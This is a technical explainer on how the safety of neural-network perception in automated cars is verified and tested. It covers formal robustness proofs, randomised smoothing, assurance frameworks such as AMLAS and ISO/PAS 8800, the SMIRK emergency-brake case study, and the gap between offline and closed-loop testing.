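α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million weights. Carmakers rarely publish the sizes of their networks, but Borg and colleagues put a large network at hundreds of millions of weights, which is not far above this. The number of weights is therefore not the only obstacle. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods for local robustness are limited either by the number of neurons or by how many inputs may change.

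The competition's small detector receives colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, while a full-HD colour image has about 6.2 million, over 750 times as many. The number of images is an even bigger problem than their size. The 72 detector problems had a combined time limit of six hours, whereas a camera that records ten images a second takes 72 images in about seven seconds.

Making a network provably robust can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on a network trained to be easy to verify, which sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. It classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and for 66% of the test images α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. With a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57% and 35%.

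### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative that treats the network as a black box. A program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "pedestrian" on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then the result of the vote stays the same within the radius

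R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all values.

The program has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62. If the change is spread evenly over the 8,112 values of the small detector's image, each value can change by about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. In a full-HD image, each can change by only 0.06 levels. Developers can often use stronger noise on larger images, but the network must still recognise the pedestrian despite the noise.

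The guarantee applies to the vote, so the car would have to hold a vote on every image. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies of each, the network would have to run 10,000 times per second. The basic formula also covers only classification, so developers have to adapt it for a detector's boxes.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method, uses held-out examples to estimate how far outputs are likely to vary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a program that uses this method because it scales better to large networks and inputs, although its guarantees are only probabilistic.

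### A pedestrian in an unseen costume

The main limit of all these methods is the property they prove. Houben and colleagues mention carnival as an event that may differ so much from the training data that a network makes wrong predictions. A costume changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a proof about the box around an image of a person in ordinary clothes does not cover an image of the same person in costume, which lies far outside that box.

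Engineers cannot solve this by enlarging the box. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, the box around every possible image contains the same uniform grey picture. A proof for an image of a pedestrian would require the network to report a pedestrian in the grey picture, and a proof for an empty road would require it to report none, so no network can satisfy both.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems, and they propose statistical ones instead. Their target is the probability of a wrong answer in use:

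Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x)

The bracket is 1 if the network is wrong on input x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability of meeting that input. This sum does include the costume. But to estimate the sum, developers need to know how often each kind of input occurs on the road, and they cannot derive that from the network.

### Rotation, fog and generated images

Researchers can make the property more realistic by replacing arbitrary pixel changes with changes that have a meaning. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel xᵢ with the colour A of the fog:

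x′ᵢ = t·xᵢ + (1 − t)·A

Here t is the share of light that gets through. If t is 0.7 and the fog has brightness 200, a dark pixel of brightness 50 rises to 95, a far larger change than a typical ε allows. But all the foggy images depend on the single number t, so a program can divide the range of t into short intervals and verify each separately. It can treat rotation the same way, with the angle in place of t. Real fog is harder to model because it hides distant objects more than near ones.

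Proofs about camera movement can cover only a small range. In one competition benchmark of indoor images from a camera that moves or turns slightly, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in half a microsecond.

If no formula describes a change, researchers can train a second network to generate the images. In another benchmark, five numbers control a generator that produces images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network being verified estimates that distance from the image. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof holds only for images the generator can produce. If its training data lacked a costume, the generator is unlikely to produce one, so the proof does not cover such unknown cases.

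### The highway motion predictor

Proofs are more useful for networks that receive a short list of measurements instead of an image. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) verified such a network, which suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest surrounding vehicles and the road, and its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and acceleration.

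Engineers can state a clear rule for this network. If there is a vehicle on the left, the mean suggested speed to the left must stay below a threshold. The rule covers all traffic situations with a vehicle on the left, so the proof is not tied to a box around one example. Cheng and colleagues first checked that the training data contained no such risky manoeuvres. They then used a mixed-integer solver to find the highest speed that each of several networks could suggest:

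| Neurons in each of four layers | Highest mean speed to the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | not found | time-out |

For the largest network, the solver could still prove in 3.1 hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. This guarantee is weak, because a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane in about 1.2 seconds.

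All the networks learned from the same data, yet some violated the rule. Developers could learn this with certainty only from the proof attempt, because the check of the training data could not have revealed it. The example also shows underspecification that engineers can measure. The proof is limited because the predictor's inputs come from perception software. If that software misses the vehicle on the left, the rule no longer applies to the inputs the predictor receives, and the proof offers no protection.

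### Proofs about the whole loop

Closed-loop verification includes the car's movement. A program starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, computes every command the network could give, and computes every state the car could reach by the next moment. It repeats this over a chosen period and checks whether any reachable state is a collision. To prove safety for a drive of any length, engineers need a set of safe states that the car can never leave. VNN-COMP included 12 control problems of this type with two to six state variables, and three programs solved all of them.

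Engineers can represent perception in such a proof by assuming a maximum measurement error. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a standing pedestrian and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. The controller brakes as soon as the measured distance is 32 metres or less. The measurement may be up to 4 metres too long, and the car travels 2 metres between images. Braking therefore begins at least 32 − 4 − 2 = 26 metres from the pedestrian, and the car stops at least 1 metre away.

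If the error can reach 6 metres, the guarantee no longer holds. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the costume, there is no distance measurement whose error can be bounded. The proof is valid only if the assumption about perception is true, and engineers can support that assumption only with measurements.

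## Which safety measures are taken while the network is specified and trained?

A braking proof that assumes a maximum perception error holds only if the perception network stays within that error, and developers shape the network mainly through data and training. In July 2019, eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). One appendix covers DNNs that learn offline from labelled examples. The companies' slides of the same title (2019) list safety measures for such networks among the building blocks of an automated car, and recommend field monitoring to complement verification and validation.

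The appendix covers networks that serve as one component among others, such as an object detector, and leaves out end-to-end networks. Wood and colleagues divide development into four steps, each of which should leave evidence for the safety case:

| Step | What developers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Set the ODD, the object classes and the required detection rates | Specifications of the data, the labels, the network's requirements and the performance measures |
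| Specify | Collect and label data, design the network | The labelled data, a report on label quality, a description of the design |
| Develop and evaluate | Train, test and compress the network | The weights and training settings, test reports, a record of the compression method |
| Deploy and monitor | Look for errors and changes in use | Records of performance, rare cases and distribution shift |

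The steps form a loop. If the network fails on some validation images, developers add more images of that kind and retrain it. Monitoring after release supplies further examples. Wood and colleagues offer their measures as potential solutions but report no measurements of how well they work.

### Data and labels

A data specification is meant to prevent gaps in the training data. Developers translate the ODD into attributes that the images must cover. These include pedestrians' size, pose and clothing, as well as weather, light and objects that partly hide the pedestrians. Wood and colleagues recommend spreading the images evenly over the attributes, so that the network also learns from uncommon conditions.

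When test data is spread evenly across conditions, the overall error rate can differ from the rate on the road. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. It misses 3% on a test set with equal numbers of day and night images, but only 1.4% on the road if a tenth of the pedestrians there appear at night. Developers therefore have to report the two rates separately or weight them by how often each condition occurs.

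A labelling specification reduces inconsistent labels by settling doubtful cases in advance, such as whether a person on a Segway counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The choice of classes also matters, because the network will perform poorly if they are hard to tell apart, such as "child" and "adult", and the planning software cannot react appropriately if they are as coarse as "moving object".

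The main difficulty is the number of combinations. For SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, Borg and colleagues had eight human figures each perform 616 movements, which gave 4,928 scenarios, all in clear daylight. Together with some geometric shapes, these produced 185 gigabytes of data. Adding three kinds of weather, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion would multiply the number by 27, to about 133,000 scenarios and five terabytes. Simulation does avoid the manual labelling or correction that real images need, because the simulator labels its own images.

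Developers must also decide what a balanced data set should match. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23% of the population and 27% of the pedestrians in collisions with vehicles, but only 12% of those killed. Borg and colleagues modelled their data on the deaths, then raised the share of women for fairness. As a result, 12.5% of their scenarios show a child, about half the share they would have had if they had followed the collision figures.

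A detector also needs training images without pedestrians, or it may learn to report a pedestrian wherever there is an upright object. The SMIRK team found it essential to include some images of cylinders, but the network learned less from these about other shapes. On the first test set, it produced 444 false detections within 80 metres, about two thirds of them on cones.

### Weighting errors by severity

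Developers can correct the equal weighting of errors in standard loss functions by giving each training example a weight cᵢ that reflects the possible harm:

(1/n) · Σ cᵢ · ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Wood and colleagues similarly suggest adding terms to the loss for measurable safety requirements. The network then makes fewer of the heavily weighted errors, but usually more errors of other kinds.

For a network that only decides whether a pedestrian is present, the price can be calculated. Suppose the true probability of a pedestrian, given the image, is p, and developers weight the examples with pedestrians w times as heavily as the rest. With cross-entropy, the most common loss for such decisions, a perfectly trained network reports the confidence

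q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

If w is 9 and p is 0.1, q is 0.5. If a car brakes for objects detected at a confidence of 50%, nine out of ten of those objects will not be pedestrians. Such ghost braking is a hazard. The confidence also no longer matches the probability, which is only 10% in this case. Developers who know the weight can convert the confidence back to a probability, but they have to remember to do so before another component uses it.

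Developers can also consider severity when they choose which trained version of a network to keep. SMIRK uses YOLOv5, an open-source detector whose standard selection rule rewards very precisely placed boxes. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a rule that accepts a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. They wanted a measure that people could interpret easily, so they also decided against adding fairness and other qualities to the rule.

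### Altered images

Data augmentation makes a network more robust. Developers add copies of training images with artificial noise, blur, fog or changed colours and keep the original labels. They can also create examples of conditions they rarely manage to record. The copies are easy to make, but the network learns only from alterations the developers have thought of, and artificial fog may differ from real fog. Wood and colleagues want real recordings to make up most of the data.

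In adversarial training, the training program looks for the most damaging alteration δ of each image within a small limit ε, and adjusts the weights to cope with it:

minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ max ℓ(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where no value in δ exceeds ±ε

If the search takes ten steps per image, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation. Accuracy on unaltered images can also drop, as it did in the verification competition for the network trained to withstand larger changes. The training also doesn't prepare a network for changes far beyond ε, such as an unfamiliar costume.

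### Confidence and uncertainty

DNNs tend to report too much confidence. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all raw scores z by a number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the temperature T that makes the confidences best fit a held-out set of images. With T = 2, the 98% confidence that the mattress on the road was a car falls to 82%, and with T = 4 it falls to 60%. The method adds almost no computation in the vehicle. But "car" still has the highest score at any temperature, so the network makes the same classification errors with lower confidence.

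A setting chosen using one set of images may also fail on another. The SMIRK team set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448, aiming for at most 0.1% false detections per image on its validation images. On the first test set, which contained other figures and shapes, the false detection rate within 80 metres was 0.42%.

An ensemble is more informative about unfamiliar objects. Developers train several networks from different random starting weights and average their confidences. The networks usually give similar results for objects that are common in the training data. For the mattress, the confidences in "car" from five networks might be 98%, 80%, 60%, 35% and 27%. The average is again 60%, but the spread shows that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Wood and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. They distinguish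 it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the scene itself, for example when a person is half hidden in the dark. Developers can use the differences between the networks' results to decide which recordings to label next.

Ensembles need a lot of computing time and memory for a car. SMIRK's recognition component took 22 milliseconds per image at the median. Five such runs in sequence would take 110 milliseconds, which is too long for a camera that records ten images a second. Monte Carlo dropout saves memory by running a single network several times, with different neurons switched off at random each time, but the repeated runs still take time. Networks trained on the same data can also share a weakness and agree on a wrong answer.

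### Fitting the network to the car's chip

Developers usually compress a trained network so that it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer. They can remove weights with little influence (pruning), train a smaller network to imitate the larger one, or store the numbers less precisely (quantisation). A common form of quantisation rounds each weight to one of 255 evenly spaced values. If the weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, the spacing is 0.01, and each weight changes by up to 0.005.

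These rounding errors are small, but they can add up across many layers. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights and occupies 14 megabytes, or roughly two bytes per weight. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the detector's size. If the rounding lowered the confidence for a pedestrian from 0.450 to 0.446, the detection would fall below the threshold and be discarded.

Wood and colleagues warn that the choice of compression method considerably affects robustness, and recommend tracking safety measures throughout compression, with short rounds of retraining in between. A compressed network, like a retrained one, may miss people it used to detect, and comparing average scores is not enough to reveal this. Developers can find these cases by comparing the two versions image by image, preferably with the compressed version running on the actual chip. Results for the original network,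 including proofs, do not automatically hold for the compressed one.

### From measures to an argument

Engineers still have to argue that the measures they chose are enough. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper from the supplier Valeo and Volkswagen, starts by describing a network's insufficiencies and then derives safety mechanisms from them. This order makes it easier to notice a weakness that no measure addresses.

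From 2019 to 2022, carmakers, suppliers and institutes in the German research project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") applied the idea to pedestrian detection. The project's researchers developed a procedure called evidence workstreams. A method developer proposes a measure against a known weakness, a data engineer supplies suitable images, a test engineer designs a test of the measure, and a safety engineer decides whether the result can serve as evidence. If the measure fails the test, the team combines it with others or tries a different one.

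In one analysis, the researchers plotted how well a network detected each pedestrian against the pedestrian's height in the image. The network generally detected taller figures better. Some of the tall figures it detected poorly were people on bicycles, which gave the team a specific weakness to investigate. The researchers also conceded that developers often cannot quantify how much a measure taken during design improves the network, and must then argue for it qualitatively.

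In Britain, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, organised the argument into six stages:

1. Engineers determine which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. They translate these into requirements that a network can meet measurably.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. Developers train the network and test it internally.
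5. Testers verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Engineers install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, and Hawkins and colleagues supply a template for it. The template links a claim, such as "the data are sufficient", to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. If verification fails, the team returns to an earlier stage and may need new data or even new requirements.

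ISO/PAS 8800 added a comparable process to the car standards. Engineers refine the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have allocated to the AI system into AI safety requirements, such as a maximum miss rate under stated conditions. The data have their own lifecycle, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. Other clauses cover the choice of architecture and development measures, verification and validation, the analysis of remaining errors, and the assurance argument that combines the results. The document leaves the permissible error rates to the manufacturer.

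### One requirement traced through SMIRK

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS from beginning to end, so readers can follow a requirement from the car to the network and back:

| Level | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Recognition component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds |
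| Network | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Data | Include every type of pedestrian expected in the ODD |
| Result for the network alone | 165 misses in 92,592 images (0.18%) |
| Result with the anomaly check | 2,927 misses (3.2%) |
| Result for the vehicle | Braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23 |

In the two collisions the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. Engineers who had not helped develop the network did the verification. They used three figures that the developers had kept out of training: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker.

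Without the anomaly check, which rejects unfamiliar images, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres. The check cut false detections from 330 (0.21%) to 23 (0.015%), but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK missed a pedestrian in nine more images for every false detection the check removed. These counts overstate the benefit, because about half of the 330 false detections were children whose boxes the network had placed imprecisely, and braking for them would have been right.

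In the published counts over all distances, the check added 13 misses of the woman, 203 of the boy and 2,546 of the road worker. Developers had trained the check on two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so the worker's clothing probably looked anomalous. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, at least 2,591 must be of him. He appears in about a third of the images, so his miss rate is above 8%.

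SMIRK still meets its requirement because the 7% limit applies to the average. But road workers are part of its ODD and spend more time on the road than most pedestrians. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group and found that the requirements held for them. Examining road workers in the same way would have exposed the problem.

A second discrepancy is that the requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image runs, while the limit in the test report is 3%. With the anomaly check, the rate was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written. Outsiders can find such errors only because the team published its complete safety case, which carmakers rarely do.

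### From a risk target to an error rate

Borg and colleagues did not derive the 7% limit on misses from an acceptable number of injuries. They took a related accuracy threshold of 93% from an example in AMLAS, added the limit on misses following earlier research, and checked that SMIRK could achieve the accuracy threshold. Critics can make the same objection to ISO/PAS 8800, because its process starts from requirements allocated to the AI system. This presupposes that somebody has set a risk target for the vehicle and broken it down into error rates for the network.

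Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input to AMLAS, and in their argument for the learned component they explicitly assume that its allocated requirements are correct. The justification for those requirements belongs in the safety case for the whole system. This division of labour is reasonable, since the permissible error rate depends on what the radar and other components can catch, which the network's developers do not control, but it leaves the hardest calculation to someone other than those developers.

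An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose missed detections may cause one pedestrian death per billion kilometres, a driverless car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once every 100,000 kilometres, and one failure to brake in ten is fatal. The car may then fail to brake in

10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁵ · 0.1) = 10⁻³

of these encounters, or one in a thousand. Suppose further that it fails to brake only if the network misses the person in five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the network may miss a pedestrian in 25% of images, because 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. If it always misses a person either in all five images or in none, it may miss only 0.1%. A limit of 7% would be generous in one case and 70 times too high in the other.

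SMIRK's misses were far from independent. Without the anomaly check, the network missed pedestrians in 0.13% of the images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 2 in 100,000 runs of five images would contain two or more misses. The actual rate was 132 in 100,000, roughly 75 times as many. Anyone who breaks down a risk target therefore has to measure how errors cluster, because limiting the average miss rate is not enough.

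Another objection is that a manufacturer can complete every step in the white paper or the ISO document without knowing how many errors each step has prevented. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Lanyi and Syguda, 2019), a presentation of the white paper by two engineers at the supplier Continental, describes the white paper's content as a minimum basis and adds that the safety case for a real product always needs additional measures specific to its ODD. Adding measures does not resolve the objection, because measures can work against each other, as a weighted loss does with calibration.

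Developers can answer this objection by testing the network with and without a measure, as the SMIRK team did with the anomaly check. Detecting a small improvement requires a lot of data. Developers need about 20,000 independent images for each version to distinguish a miss rate of 0.3% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence. SMIRK's verification set has more than 200,000 images, but those with pedestrians come from only 1,848 scenarios, and neighbouring images from the same scenario are nearly identical.

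## What do tests on recorded data and in simulation show?

Developers can check whether a safety measure works by running the network on recorded images with known answers. These tests are quick to repeat, and much of the evidence about a network comes from them. But a recording stays the same when the network makes a mistake, whereas in a real car the mistake changes where the car goes and therefore what its camera records next. Developers therefore also let the network drive a simulated car, and the results often differ from those on recorded images.

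### Held-out recordings and slices

A score on held-out images applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, tested networks that predict lane changes on two public highway datasets, highD and NGSIM. Every network did better on the dataset it was trained on, and switching datasets reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset would not have revealed this drop. A classifier could tell the two datasets apart more than 90% of the time, but it did no better than guessing at telling apart two parts of the same dataset.

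Even when the recordings are suitable, an average score can hide a weakness, as it did with SMIRK's road workers. It can also lead developers to choose the worse of two versions, as in this invented example with 100,000 pedestrians:

| | Missed by version A | Missed by version B |
|---|---|---|
| 99,800 people on foot | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 200 wheelchair users | 40% | 60% |
| All pedestrians | 1.08% | 1.02% |

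Version B has the better overall score but misses more than half of the wheelchair users. Testers can discover this by scoring slices of the test set separately, such as night, rain or wheelchair users, but they need labels for these attributes. Slices also shrink quickly when testers combine attributes. If a tenth of the wheelchair users appear at night, and a tenth of those in rain, only two people are left.

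Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how a small slice affects a safety argument. They tested a detector that finds road users in the data of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The recordings came from Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The detector missed the vehicle directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes, which is only three misses. To allow for chance, they added a margin to each rate:

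2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N)

Here m is the measured miss rate, N is the number of frames, and 2.58 corresponds to 99% confidence. The upper limit is 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11.0% for crowded ones. The safety argument must therefore use a higher miss rate for crowded scenes, even though their measured rate was slightly lower. The formula also requires the frames to be independent, so near-copies from the same drive would make the margin too small.

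### Counting dangerous misses

Testers can give more weight to errors that matter more for safety, for example with a weighted miss rate:

Σ wᵢ·mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the detector misses pedestrian i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is larger for people near the car. In a hypothetical test with 100 nearby and 900 distant pedestrians, one detector misses 2 nearby and 40 distant people, or 4.2% of the total, and another misses 20 nearby and 10 distant people, or 3.0%. If nearby people count ten times as much, the miss rates become 3.2% and 11.1%, and the first detector is clearly better.

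The factor of ten is arbitrary, however, and "nearby" depends on speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop. Salay and colleagues start from a specific hazard instead, so they don't have to choose weights. For a collision with a stopped car, they count only frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly treats a missed car as hazardous only within a region of interest. Such a metric is easier to justify, but engineers need a separate one for every hazard.

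### From missed images to a collision

As with the risk target for a driverless car, the danger depends on how misses cluster. A simple model shows how strongly. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and r is the probability that another miss follows a miss. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.01 · r⁹:

| Probability of another miss after a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Ten misses in a row |
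|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | about 1 image | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 images | 0.002% |
| 90% | 10 images | 0.4% |
| 100% | the whole encounter | 1% |

All four networks have the same miss rate per image, so testers cannot distinguish them by the usual score. They have to measure how long each run of consecutive misses lasts, which requires labelled video rather than separate images.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle that its detector missed from time to time. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. Real detectors do produce short gaps, and according to *Failing to Learn* (2017), a tracker can often bridge them. But SMIRK's misses were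 clustered, so developers cannot assume that gaps will be short.

Salay and colleagues carried the calculation through to a crash. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Its tracker keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, then leads to a collision. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, and the longest approach lasts 55 frames. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of at least 14 is

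Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

For ordinary scenes, the upper limit of 6.7% per frame gives a result of about 1 in 87,000 approaches. The measured rate of 5.2% would give about 6 in 10 million, so a small uncertainty per frame makes a large difference over a whole approach. For crowded scenes, the upper limit of 11.0% gives about 1 in 500. Combining the results from the two upper limits gives an overall limit of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this overall limit, so recording more of them would be the most efficient way to lower it.

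Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, so the limit would allow a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The test doesn't rule out a rate that high, but the real rate may be far lower, partly because they count any 14 misses as a crash, even if the tracker could have bridged them.

The calculation also assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate only for typical cars. If a car looks unusual, a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector always missed it, at least 1 in 1,000 approaches would end in a crash, ten times the calculated limit. The miss rate per frame would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which a test of 1,479 frames could not detect.

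### Neuron coverage and transformed images

Testers also need to judge whether their images are varied enough. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage for this purpose. Its program takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for images on which they disagree and which also activate new neurons (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image.

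In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests leave much of a network unexamined. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. The definition of "active" probably explains part of the difference. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage, the share of neurons activated, is 67% if a neuron counts as active above zero but 17% if the threshold is 0.75.

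DeepTest, a program that Tian and colleagues published in 2018, applied the idea to steering networks. It rotates and scales driving images or adds fog and rain, and looks for combinations that activate more neurons. If T is such a change and f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the test requires

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ tolerance

With this rule, called a metamorphic relation, testers again need no new labels. Fog should not change where the road goes, but a large rotation may, so testers have to check that the correct answer has stayed the same.

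Fog and rain are useful tests whether or not they raise coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier programs probably found errors because they searched for adversarial images (images altered to cause mistakes), not because coverage was high. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this with 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which compute steering angles. They modified two standard attack programs to activate more neurons, and compared coverage with the number of errors. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, images were less natural when coverage was higher.

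Harel-Canada and colleagues count only successful attacks as errors, so their study doesn't show whether coverage helps to find other errors, such as failures to detect wheelchair users. They warn against making coverage the goal, and their results support that warning, but they don't call coverage useless.

Researchers have since proposed many replacements. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes surprise adequacy, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. Input domain coverage uses a second network to describe images by a few learned features and checks how many combinations of these features occur in the test set. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, measures how widely the neuron outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together.

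*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce the outputs 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The developers of NLC therefore ignore tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, which changed it by up to 10% in the paper's experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

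*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) presents a method developed for obstacle detection on freight trains. The method divides images into classes according to how the network processes them, and uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining error rate with a confidence limit. An error rate is more useful for a safety case than a coverage percentage, provided the test images represent real operation.

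### Recorded images and closed-loop driving

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares tests on fixed images (offline) with tests in which the network drives (online). It covers Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from a public competition that compute a steering angle from camera images. The simulator PreScan produced 90 drives with different roads, traffic and weather.

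In the offline test, each network received images from a car that was following the correct path. Its result was unacceptable if the average steering error was 2.5° or more. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car, and the result was unacceptable if the car moved about one metre or more from the centre of its lane. The limits correspond to each other because a car at 30 km/h whose direction is wrong by 2.5° drifts about one metre in 2.7 seconds:

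8.33 m/s · 2.7 s · sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 m

The two tests disagreed in 46% of the drives for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda:

| Network | Acceptable in both | Unacceptable in both | Unacceptable only offline | Unacceptable only online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 1 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 0 | 57 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 1 | 53 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 unsafe drives, or two thirds. It raised only two alarms that the online test did not confirm. Both alarms were close to the limits, and the roads were too short for the car to drift further.

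Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that add up. In one drive, the error was below 1° in every image, yet the car moved more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. At 30 km/h, a constant error of 1° in direction moves a car about that far in ten seconds. Each error also changes the next image. Once the car has drifted towards the kerb, the network must steer from a position that does not appear in a recording of correct driving.

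The offline and online results disagree partly because the offline score is an average and the online score records the worst moment. The networks also drove poorly, with 83% of all drives unsafe, and better networks might produce different proportions. But the main finding has independent support from Codevilla and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between offline and online results in 2018, although a better choice of images and error measure strengthened it. Ul Haq and colleagues consider offline tests sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, because its errors do not move the car.

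Online tests are slow because a single drive can take up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore used more than 700 drives to look for conditions in which developers could rely on the offline result. No rule was more than 71% accurate at predicting when offline and online results would agree, and the rules differed from one network to another.

### Choosing scenarios and searching for failures

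In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a drive by attributes such as road type, weather and the positions of other vehicles, and the simulator calculates what happens. Ul Haq and colleagues used 32 attributes, which allow more than 2³² combinations. If each combination takes 20 minutes to simulate, running them all on one computer would take more than 160,000 years.

Their 90 drives instead contain every pair of attribute values at least once. This method, called pairwise testing, finds any failure that depends on only two conditions, but it can miss one that depends on three. With two values for each of three attributes, four scenarios cover all pairs:

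| Scenario | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | on foot |
| 2 | day | rain | in a wheelchair |
| 3 | night | dry | in a wheelchair |
| 4 | night | rain | on foot |

None of them has a wheelchair user on a rainy night.

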